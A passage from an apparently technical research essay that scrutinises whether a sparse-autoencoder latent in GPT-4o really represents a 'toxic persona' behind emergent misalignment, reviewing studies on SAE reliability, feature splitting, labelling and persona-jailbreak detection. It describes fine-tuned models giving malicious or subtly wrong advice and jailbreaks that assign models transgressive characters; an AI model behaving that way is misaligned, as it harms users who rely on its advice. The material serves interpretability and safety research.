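A later post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error terms from the relevant circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in the late-middle layers repaired it completely. One explanation is that the errors carry intermediate results which the model spreads over several layers. Wang and colleagues' SAE reads only the middle layer of GPT-4o, so a feature that is only partly computed at that layer could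 count as error there and appear as a clear latent in a later layer.

### High scores without the right features

Explained variance also doesn't show whether the latents match the model's true features. Nobody has a list of GPT-4o's true features to check against, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen.

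The synthetic data had 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a weighted sum of the features present, about 20 on average. The SAEs trained on these activations came in four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), all with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. The measure of recovery was each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any decoder vector, with 0.8 as the mark of a good match.

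In the easier version, all features are equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance.

In the more realistic version, the most common features appear in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The designs were much better at recovering frequent features and missed almost all of the many rare ones.

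The feature frequencies help to explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still score well. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, and the most common 43% account for more than 98%, so an SAE loses little by ignoring the rest. With 3,200 directions crowded into 100 dimensions, wrong combinations can also often come close to the right activation. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mathematicians already knew that a dictionary can reconstruct data well without being the true one.

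GPT-4o's SAE is a TopK design, which did best in both versions but still missed more than half of the features in the realistic one. A villain's voice may be rare in ordinary text, and a helpful-sounding assistant that deliberately gives bad advice is probably rarer. The amount of training data partly offsets this rarity, because a feature that appears once in a million tokens would still appear about 136,000 times in 136 billion.

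Korznikov and colleagues are sceptical of TopK's advantage. They call it an artefact of their simplified data, because TopK did not stand out on real activations. But tests on real activations cannot measure recovery, since nobody knows the true features there. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, it explained 89.7% of the variance, and the average similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained almost the same share, 89.1%, but its average similarity was only 0.49. These results are some reason to trust a TopK dictionary more than the others, and they show that two SAEs can explain nearly the same share of variance but differ in how well they recover the true features.

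### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it is unable to learn properly. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder has random decoder vectors that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder responds to random patterns. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
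- A soft-frozen decoder may change its vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They scored the SAEs in several ways. For interpretability, they had one language model describe each latent and another predict from the description which texts activate it. For probing, they used a simple classifier to recognize a concept, such as sentiment or the language of a text, from one or five latents. For editing, they changed the latents for a word such as "Paris" so that the model placed the city in Japan, and checked whether it still described the inhabitants as French-speaking.

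In the headline comparison, a handicapped dictionary scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for a fully trained one, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents, give a fuller picture:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
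| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline result is based on whichever handicapped version did best on each test. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in probing but does badly in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches it in editing but falls behind in probing. Across models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good. It is fair to say that the handicapped versions nearly matched the trained SAEs, but slightly too strong to say that they matched them.

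The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction it has learned. Two random directions in this Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which allows a learned component of at most 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69, but editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. These results still support their main point that the usual tests hardly distinguish a well-trained dictionary from a poor one.

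Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found something similar with a more drastic control. They randomized the language model instead of the SAE, drawing the model's weights from a normal distribution and leaving them untrained. The SAE's latents were about as interpretable as those for a trained model. A likely reason is that even an untrained network passes on information about which words are in the text, so latents can respond to recognizable kinds of text without reflecting anything the model has learned.

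These results weaken the argument that the toxic persona latent must be a real feature of GPT-4o because its top texts share a recognizable theme. They weaken the steering evidence much less. Probing and the interpretability test mostly concern when a latent is active, and the editing test changes many latents at once, whereas steering with latent #10 uses a single decoder vector. A random vector would be unlikely to make GPT-4o consistently act like a villain.

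The GPT-4o SAE also had more training, with each latent active about 4 million times on average, against roughly 1 million in the Gemma experiment. That may have let its decoder vectors move further from their random starting points, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. A direct control would repeat the whole search on an open model with a frozen-decoder SAE. If the best of 1,000 random directions had an effect close to that of the best trained latent, training the dictionary would have contributed little to finding such a direction.

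### A dictionary from web text, applied to chat

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the base model's activations on pre-training documents, then applied it to conversations with the chat model and its misaligned copies. Both the model and the text differed from those used in training, and each difference could increase the reconstruction error.

They expected the SAE to carry over because the bad fine-tuning was brief and should have left most representations similar. For longer fine-tuning, they suggest researchers may need other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary from the activations of two models. This argument covers the step from the chat model to its misaligned copies, but not the much longer training that turned the base model into a chat model.

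Little outside evidence exists on how well SAEs transfer across that earlier step. In a forum comment, interpretability researcher Taras Kutsyk relayed other people's reports that SAEs fail to transfer to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B. The transfer cannot have failed completely in GPT-4o, because latent #10 responds to persona jailbreaks in chat and steers the chat model.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* includes a small experiment on the training text. Its authors, Arditi and Chen, trained four SAEs on layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different mixtures:

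- 70% pre-training text, 30% chat and about 0.5% examples of the kind that cause emergent misalignment
- 70% pre-training text and 30% chat
- chat only
- pre-training text only

Arditi and Chen ran the same comparison of a normal and a misaligned model through each SAE and measured how strongly the resulting latents steered answers to multiple-choice questions. The SAE trained only on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment. Training on chat data worked well even without any misaligned examples. They say they are not very confident in this result and that a firm claim would need more work.

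Their design may also have put the pre-training dictionary at a particular disadvantage. They measured the shift at the last token before the assistant's reply, a chat-format token that would rarely occur in ordinary documents. Wang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a conversation, most of which are ordinary words. Their dictionary is also 16 times larger and was trained on about 270 times as many tokens. However, all four Llama dictionaries were trained on the chat model's own activations, so the experiment tests only the change of text. With OpenAI's SAE, the model changed as well.

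If the result holds for GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues missed some relevant latents. The persona label could also be wrong, because an SAE has to describe every activation with the latents it has, so a concept without its own latent can appear as activity in a neighbouring one. This can happen in the toy dictionary, with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), when it keeps only one latent. If the model represents a concept in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), for which the dictionary has no entry, the fourth latent gets the highest score, 0.96, and reconstructs 92% of the squared length. Anyone reading the latents would conclude that the fourth latent's concept was present.

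Pre-training text is full of fictional villains and sarcastic narrators, and probably has far fewer examples of an AI assistant that gives careless advice. Suppose bad fine-tuning mainly strengthens a representation of such an assistant. A dictionary trained on web text might show this change as a rise in its nearest latents, which could well be the ones for villains and sarcasm. Steering with those latents would still cause misalignment, because their directions overlap with that of the careless assistant, and the answers would have the theatrical style of the texts the latents came from. Repeating the search with a dictionary trained on GPT-4o's own chats would test this. If a villain latent still ranked first, the villain label would be less likely to be a product of the web text.

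## Whether one latent is one thing: splitting, absorption and chance

Latent #10, the toxic persona latent, comes from a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. A dictionary of another size, or one of the same size trained from different random starting weights, might have split it into several latents or made it part of a broader one.

### How one villain becomes three

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, latents for algebra and geometry may replace a latent for mathematics.

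Suppose a model represents villainy in one direction, and monologue, sarcasm and role-play in three others at right angles to it. In that order, the activations for three equally common kinds of text are:

- villain monologue: (2, 1, 0, 0)
- cruel sarcasm: (2, 0, 1, 0)
- jailbreak role-play: (2, 0, 0, 1)

Only one latent can be active at a time, and there is no constant offset. If the dictionary has a single latent, the decoder vector with the smallest squared error points along (6, 1, 1, 1). The latent is active on all three kinds of text and reconstructs 87% of the squared length of their vectors. Anyone reading those texts would label it "villain".

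A dictionary with three latents can assign one to each kind of text and reconstruct everything perfectly, but it then has no latent for villainy itself. Any two of its decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the villainy component.

Splitting can also affect a search like the one that found latent #10. If fine-tuning makes all three kinds of text more common, the activity of one latent in the small dictionary rises a lot. In the larger dictionary, the same change in the model is spread across three latents, each rising a little over a third as much, so each would rank lower.

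### When the general latent goes missing

Sometimes a general latent survives but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a general villain latent and a specific one for jailbreak role-play. Since this role-play always involves villainy, training can build the villainy direction into the specific latent's decoder vector and leave the general latent inactive on those cases. The dictionary then needs one active latent instead of two, and training rewards that sparsity.

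Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its decoder vector contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. It was active enough to contribute about as much of that direction as the general latent normally would. Removing the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its decoder vector.

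They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a softer form, in which both latents are active but the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger.

GPT-4o's dictionary is at least 30 times wider than the Gemma dictionaries in that study, so an inactive latent #10 is weak evidence that whatever it represents is absent. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers rated as misaligned while #10 was hardly active, and a narrower latent might have carried the same direction in those models. One could check by projecting the activations onto #10's decoder vector instead of relying on the latent's activity. Absorption is evidently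 not a problem for persona jailbreaks, since #10 is strongly active on them.

### When one latent is a mixture

If a dictionary is too small, one latent can instead mix correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with one latent on data with two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only the first. When the second feature occurred in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it, the latent mixed in about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the two features tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount of the second. The single villain latent above, (6, 1, 1, 1), is a mixture of this kind.

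To look for hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to existing SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

Latent #10 could therefore contain some of any feature that often accompanies toxic speech and has no latent of its own. Steering with #10 would then steer those features too. A dictionary this large should reduce the problem, but GPT-4o probably also represents far more features than Gemma 2 2B does. Changing the dictionary's size can't solve both problems, because absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink.

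### Is there a right size?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE dictionary would converge on the model's true units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first tests what happens when latents from larger SAEs are moved into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they must have carried information it lacked, which means smaller SAEs are incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. Other latents duplicated ones already in the smaller SAE, so they made reconstruction worse when added and helped only when they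 replaced those latents.

They then trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, to see whether the latents had parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

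Larger dictionaries can thus combine concepts as well as divide them. Latent #89, which Wang and colleagues label "sarcastic advice", could combine sarcasm, advice and recklessness. Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and no very large dictionaries, but the same method would work on GPT-4o's decoder vectors.

### A different seed, a different dictionary

Chance also affects what a dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Many latents in one SAE had no match in the other. Some of the unmatched latents still had good descriptions, including a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Across nine SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other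 eight.

Later studies have given very different figures. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) both used Pythia 70M, a very small open model. All three require a cosine similarity of about 0.7 for a match.

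| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
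| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder match across three runs | under 2% |

The last two rows concern the same layer of the same model. The stricter criterion explains part of the gap between them, but Jedryszek and Crook matched fewer than 10% of latents even when they compared decoder vectors alone. The amount of training may explain much of the rest. Among latents that recurred in all or none of Lim and colleagues' runs, the share that recurred in all rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion.

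Nobody has published a second SAE for GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether latent #10 would recur in one. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between SAEs that were larger or used TopK, and GPT-4o's SAE is both large and TopK. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to respond to surface patterns: 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents. Latent #10 responds to a manner of speaking across long passages, which makes it more like the stable latents.

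Evidence about which latents recur also favours the sarcasm latents. Lim and colleagues found that latents with closer neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur, and that average similarity to the ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of recurrence. They had expected the opposite, because training could place such latents in many slightly different positions. Matched latents also responded to the same tokens, so the matches were not just accidents of a crowded area. However, their largest model had only 410 million parameters, and similarity among ten selected latents is not quite the same as having ten close neighbours.

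Checking whether latents recur across training runs also helps address the earlier finding that SAEs can look interpretable even when the language model is untrained. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed. Training a second SAE on GPT-4o and looking for a close match to latent #10 would be expensive, but it would show whether the latent arose by chance in one run.

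### Attempts at repair

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most, and briefly trained an SAE starting from them. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance.

When Jedryszek and Crook penalized large weights, the share of live latents that recurred rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the success rate of steering rose from 6% to 13%. But about 90% of the latents died, and the researchers suspect that much of the benefit came simply from the smaller dictionary. For safety work, the gains may not be worth the loss if the dead latents include rare but dangerous ones.

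Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that general concepts keep their own latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that they reduce splitting and absorption but do not guarantee the same latents in every run. Chanin and colleagues found that they also show more hedging, because the inner dictionaries are small. *C²R* (2026) explains that another design, OrtSAE, penalizes similarity between decoder vectors. OrtSAE would be a bad choice for studying the sarcasm latents, because it would push their decoder vectors apart whether or not GPT-4o keeps them separate.

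### Ten mechanisms, one, or a region

Four of the ten latents concern kinds of sarcasm: sarcastic advice (#89), satire (#31), sarcasm in fiction (#55) and "what not to do" (#340). Their decoder vectors overlap the most, but Wang and colleagues do not consider them equivalent.

The ten latents differ to some extent in their effects and in the training data they respond to, as we would expect if they were separate mechanisms. Steering with #10, #31 and #55 leads to different kinds of bad answers. Obviously wrong advice tends to activate #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tends to activate #249, a latent for understatement. These differences are also evidence against a single mechanism split into ten interchangeable pieces. But separate mechanisms would not explain why the decoder vectors overlap.

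A third possibility is that the latents cover a region of activation space, with a shared component and some differences between them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that this happens with concepts that vary continuously. Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, colours and dates on curved surfaces, and SAEs often cover such a surface with many latents, each responding to one patch. SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the surface differently but equally well. Steering with one latent can also push activations off the surface, which might partly explain why steered answers sound so exaggerated. Mockery, cruelty and menace could plausibly form a similar continuum, although Bhalla and colleagues did not study them.

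The region seems to me the best fit, but the overlap is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because Wang and colleagues selected all ten latents for their effect on the same misalignment score. Any direction that raises the score must affect the later computations that produce malicious answers, so some similarity is likely even if the latents represent different things.

A better test would adapt the experiment on the word "short". Researchers could average the ten decoder vectors, steer with the average, and then steer with what remains of each vector after removing the average. If only the average caused misalignment, the latents' effect would come from a shared component. If the remainders caused just as much misalignment, the case for separate mechanisms would be stronger.

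### Why removing one latent can mislead

If fine-tuning raises the activity of each of the three villain latents by 1, the villainy component of the activation rises by 2.68. Resetting one latent to its old value removes only a third of this rise, even if villainy causes all of the misbehaviour. If 1.5 units of villainy are enough to make the model misbehave, it still misbehaves just as much after the reset. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither the latent nor the villain persona matters much.

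Removing the latent's *direction*, meaning everything that lies along its decoder vector, has a very different effect. It eliminates 87% of the rise in villainy, because the other two latents also write partly in that direction. Steering backwards with the same latent could cancel the whole rise. Wang and colleagues used backward steering, so their results show that #10's direction overlaps with the cause of the misalignment, but not how much of that cause acts through #10 itself.

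Experiments on other models suggest that the cause of misalignment is often spread over several directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that removing one persona direction from a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. The remaining misalignment could come from other parts of the same region or from an unrelated cause.

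*BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains selected latents during fine-tuning. Constraining more latents typically reduced misalignment further, and constraining one set of 42 reduced it by 95%. But constraining latents may not be enough if training can reach the same region by other routes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a soft penalty on misalignment latents had stopped working by the second pass through the data. When the researchers projected out a whole subspace instead, misalignment had not returned by that point.

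These concentrated effects are also part of a much broader change. In the open-weight models studied in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuning shifted between 7% and 27% of latents. Most of the 200 latents with the largest rises and falls had nothing obvious to do with alignment, and many concerned things such as conversation structure.

### What survives splitting

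A direction can be useful without being a natural unit of the model. Adding #10's decoder vector makes GPT-4o misaligned whether or not another dictionary would contain the same latent, so a developer can use the direction to steer or monitor the model. Splitting is a problem for the stronger claims that there is one toxic persona latent, that it is the strongest possible one, or that it corresponds to exactly one character.

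Claims about a subspace, meaning all the combinations of a set of directions, are more robust. In the toy case, the larger dictionary has no villain latent, but its three decoder vectors add up to a vector parallel to (6, 1, 1, 1), the direction of the original villain latent. The space they span therefore still contains that direction. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that individual unstable latents in GPT-2 rarely recurred, but the subspaces they spanned did. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a plane. The SAEs found roughly the same plane each time but usually divided it differently.

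A subspace claim is also less specific. A subspace with more directions is more likely to contain one that steers the model, so the claim needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, ten random directions capture about 0.1% of a typical vector's squared length. If the space spanned by the ten GPT-4o latents captured much more of the change from bad fine-tuning, and removing that space stopped the misalignment, the claim would hold however the dictionary divided the space. Wang and colleagues steered with the latents one at a time, so their experiments do not settle whether the claim holds.

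## How latents get their labels, and how labels go wrong

A latent is at first identified only by its number in a dictionary. People or language models label it later, after reading some of the texts on which it is active. The label "toxic persona" therefore needs its own evidence, in addition to the steering scores.

### The standard procedure

Nobody can read texts for 2.1 million latents, so researchers usually leave most of the labelling to a language model. OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for neurons, the individual units of a network, and others adapted it to SAEs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical version:

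1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Pick 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the latent. Show them to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model along with other passages, and ask which of them activate the latent. The more it gets right, the higher the label's score.

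The third step has several variants. In detection, the scoring model judges whole passages. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million latents costs about $200.

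The texts that o3 and the researchers read came from two public collections, WebText (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (chatbot conversations), not from the SAE's training data. Wang and colleagues report no detection, fuzzing or simulation scores for their ten labels.

### What the top texts leave out

The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a latent most strongly, they often got concise labels that described those passages accurately but missed the rest of what activates the latent. When they sampled passages across all activation strengths, some labels became too broad to be useful.

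Suppose a latent is active on 10,000 passages. Villains are speaking in 90 of the 100 passages with the strongest activity, but in only 10% of the other 9,900, which are mostly rude jokes, quarrels and crime reports. Anyone who reads only the top 100 will label the latent "villain", but that label fits just 1,080 of the 10,000 passages. Even if activity is ten times stronger in the top 100 than in the rest, passages where villains speak account for only 17% of the latent's total activity.

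The total matters because Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their average activity over all tokens. The rise in latent #10 after bad fine-tuning could come from a few strong activations, like those in the published texts, or from many weak ones on text that nobody has described. A plot of its activity at each token, before and after fine-tuning, would distinguish the two.

Paulo and colleagues also expect their method to do badly on latents that depend on more text than its 32-token passages contain. Many of the ten GPT-4o latents seem to be of this kind. They track something that large parts of a document share, and the individual tokens that activate them have no obvious connection to the label.

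*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a newer labeling method, uses a language model to judge whether a latent has one clear meaning, and requires the evidence to be near the token where the latent is most active. Latent #10 might well fail that test. It could still be meaningful, but a long passage has a subject, a speaker, a tone and a genre, so it is harder to tell which of them the latent tracks.

### Texts that fit the label but leave the latent inactive

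A label also predicts which texts will activate the latent, including texts that the labeller never saw. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels for many SAEs. One latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but texts generated to fit that label did not activate it. The latent instead activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

That label was too broad. In other cases, the latent itself activates on some texts but not on similar ones, so no reasonable label would fit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated a latent, without the latent's label, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. They tested 1,347 latents from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary whose labels had scored at least 0.9.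 Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages do not explain these failures. Human raters who did not know which passages were which judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

Such failures are uncommon, at about 6%. But Tian and colleagues first excluded almost 80% of the latents they sampled, which were either rarely active or often became inactive when passages were cut to about 20 tokens. A latent that depends on long contexts could easily be among those excluded. Failures were also more common in wider dictionaries, and GPT-4o's dictionary is twice as wide as the widest they tested.

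The closest parallel to the "toxic persona" label is the "reasoning" label, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove wrong in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They picked out latents that distinguish reasoning from other text, then inserted a few tokens associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents became active. For each of the others, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed the latent.

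Inserting a few tokens probably would not activate latent #10, since no particular words seem to trigger it. The other half of the method would be more informative. A language model could rewrite a villain's speech politely, or write a moderation guide that lists toxic remarks without a character who says them. If the latent was inactive on the polite speech but active on the guide, "toxic" would be a better label than "toxic persona".

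### What a high score is worth

Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited OpenAI's original labels, which GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). They tested 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in a test sentence but active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

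Their explanation is that OpenAI calculated each score from only ten texts, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. A neuron that is active only on "2000" might be labeled "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

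Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled with years, they might give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the value it takes when the prompt names another year, and see whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. These error rates may not apply to latents, because single neurons often mix several concepts, which is one reason researchers moved to SAEs. The sampling problem still applies to latents, because rare text that contradicts a label is just as easy to miss.

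Some scores can be high without anyone reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia crops the activating passages around the strongest activation, so it falls on the middle token 91% of the time. In the counterexamples, the middle token is almost never marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked has an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but the rule still scores 0.880 if the marks in the counterexamples are placed at random.

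The labels still have some predictive value. When Chen removed the cue by cutting passages at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity using the right labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The model's scores also ranked the latents similarly with and without the cue.

Luck also affects the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the label and the phrasing. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For three of the four types of score, the ten best latents in one random draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The labels themselves stayed similar in meaning. A single score for "toxic persona" would therefore be of little use, but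 a second labelling run might well produce a similar label.

A score also needs a baseline, because labels can score well even when the language model is untrained or, as Korznikov and colleagues found, when parts of the dictionary are random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) is the later version of their study of untrained networks. It also compares the kinds of latent that received these scores, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

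Latents from randomized models tend to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models become less tied to single tokens in later layers. Latent #10 resembles the second group. The high scores for randomized models are a serious problem for treating a good label for a single-word latent as proof that the model learned something, but they are less of a problem for a latent that is active on insults, war stories and role-play instructions.

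### The evidence for "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues labeled latent #10 using five kinds of evidence, three about what activates it and two about how it affects the output.

The pre-training texts are summarized as quotes from morally questionable characters, but the three published examples fit this description unevenly. In the first, two captured Second World War airmen laugh about shooting at mansions on a mountainside. The second is a mock-patriotic account of Texas and its oil that treats the wartime use of German prisoners as a welcome return of slavery. The third is a news item about the Ernies, an Australian award for sexist remarks. It mentions students who handed out drink holders with a slogan that made light of rape.

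Only the airmen are characters who speak for themselves. The Texas passage has a sardonic narrator, who would fit one of the sarcasm latents just as well, and the news item is about people who condemn such remarks. "Cruelty treated as a joke" and "offensive views, quoted or parodied" would each cover all three texts, and "the Second World War" would cover two. Wang and colleagues also note that the tokens with the highest activity often aren't the ones that reveal anything bad, so the highlighting doesn't show which label is right.

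The chat examples are closer to the label, although only one clearly involves a persona. In that one, the model plays a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. Another contains racist jokes and a request to complete sentences in a toxic way. In the third, a user asks for insulting examples that are "even more offensive". "Requests for offensive content" describes these at least as well as "toxic persona".

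The jailbreak test is the best of the five because it uses new data to test a specific prediction. After seeing the chat examples, Wang and colleagues predicted that latent #10 would be most active on jailbreaks that give the model a new character. They collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had o3-mini decide which of them describe an "atypical and transgressive" persona in detail. They then tried to identify these persona jailbreaks using the latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt.

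AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak has a higher peak than a randomly chosen prompt of another kind, with 0.5 being chance. It was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. The second figure is more impressive because both groups try to get around the rules, so a latent for rule-breaking in general would not separate them well.

The test leaves one combination out:

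| | Prompt describes a character | Prompt describes no character |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to break the rules | Persona jailbreaks: strong activity | Other jailbreaks: weaker activity |
| Harmless | No separate result | Ordinary instructions: very little activity |

Prompts that ask for harmless characters, such as a kindly grandmother or a cheerful pirate, would help test whether the latent represents a toxic persona. If the latent were also active on those prompts, it might represent role-play in general, and the toxicity might come from the texts that Wang and colleagues happened to examine.

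Length could also explain part of the result, because each additional token gives a prompt another chance to reach a high peak. If each token independently had a 1% chance of exceeding some threshold, a 20-token instruction would exceed it 18% of the time and a 500-token jailbreak more than 99% of the time. A prompt that describes a character in detail is likely to be long, and Wang and colleagues do not report matching the groups for length. As with Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, it would help to know how well a rule that only counts tokens performs.

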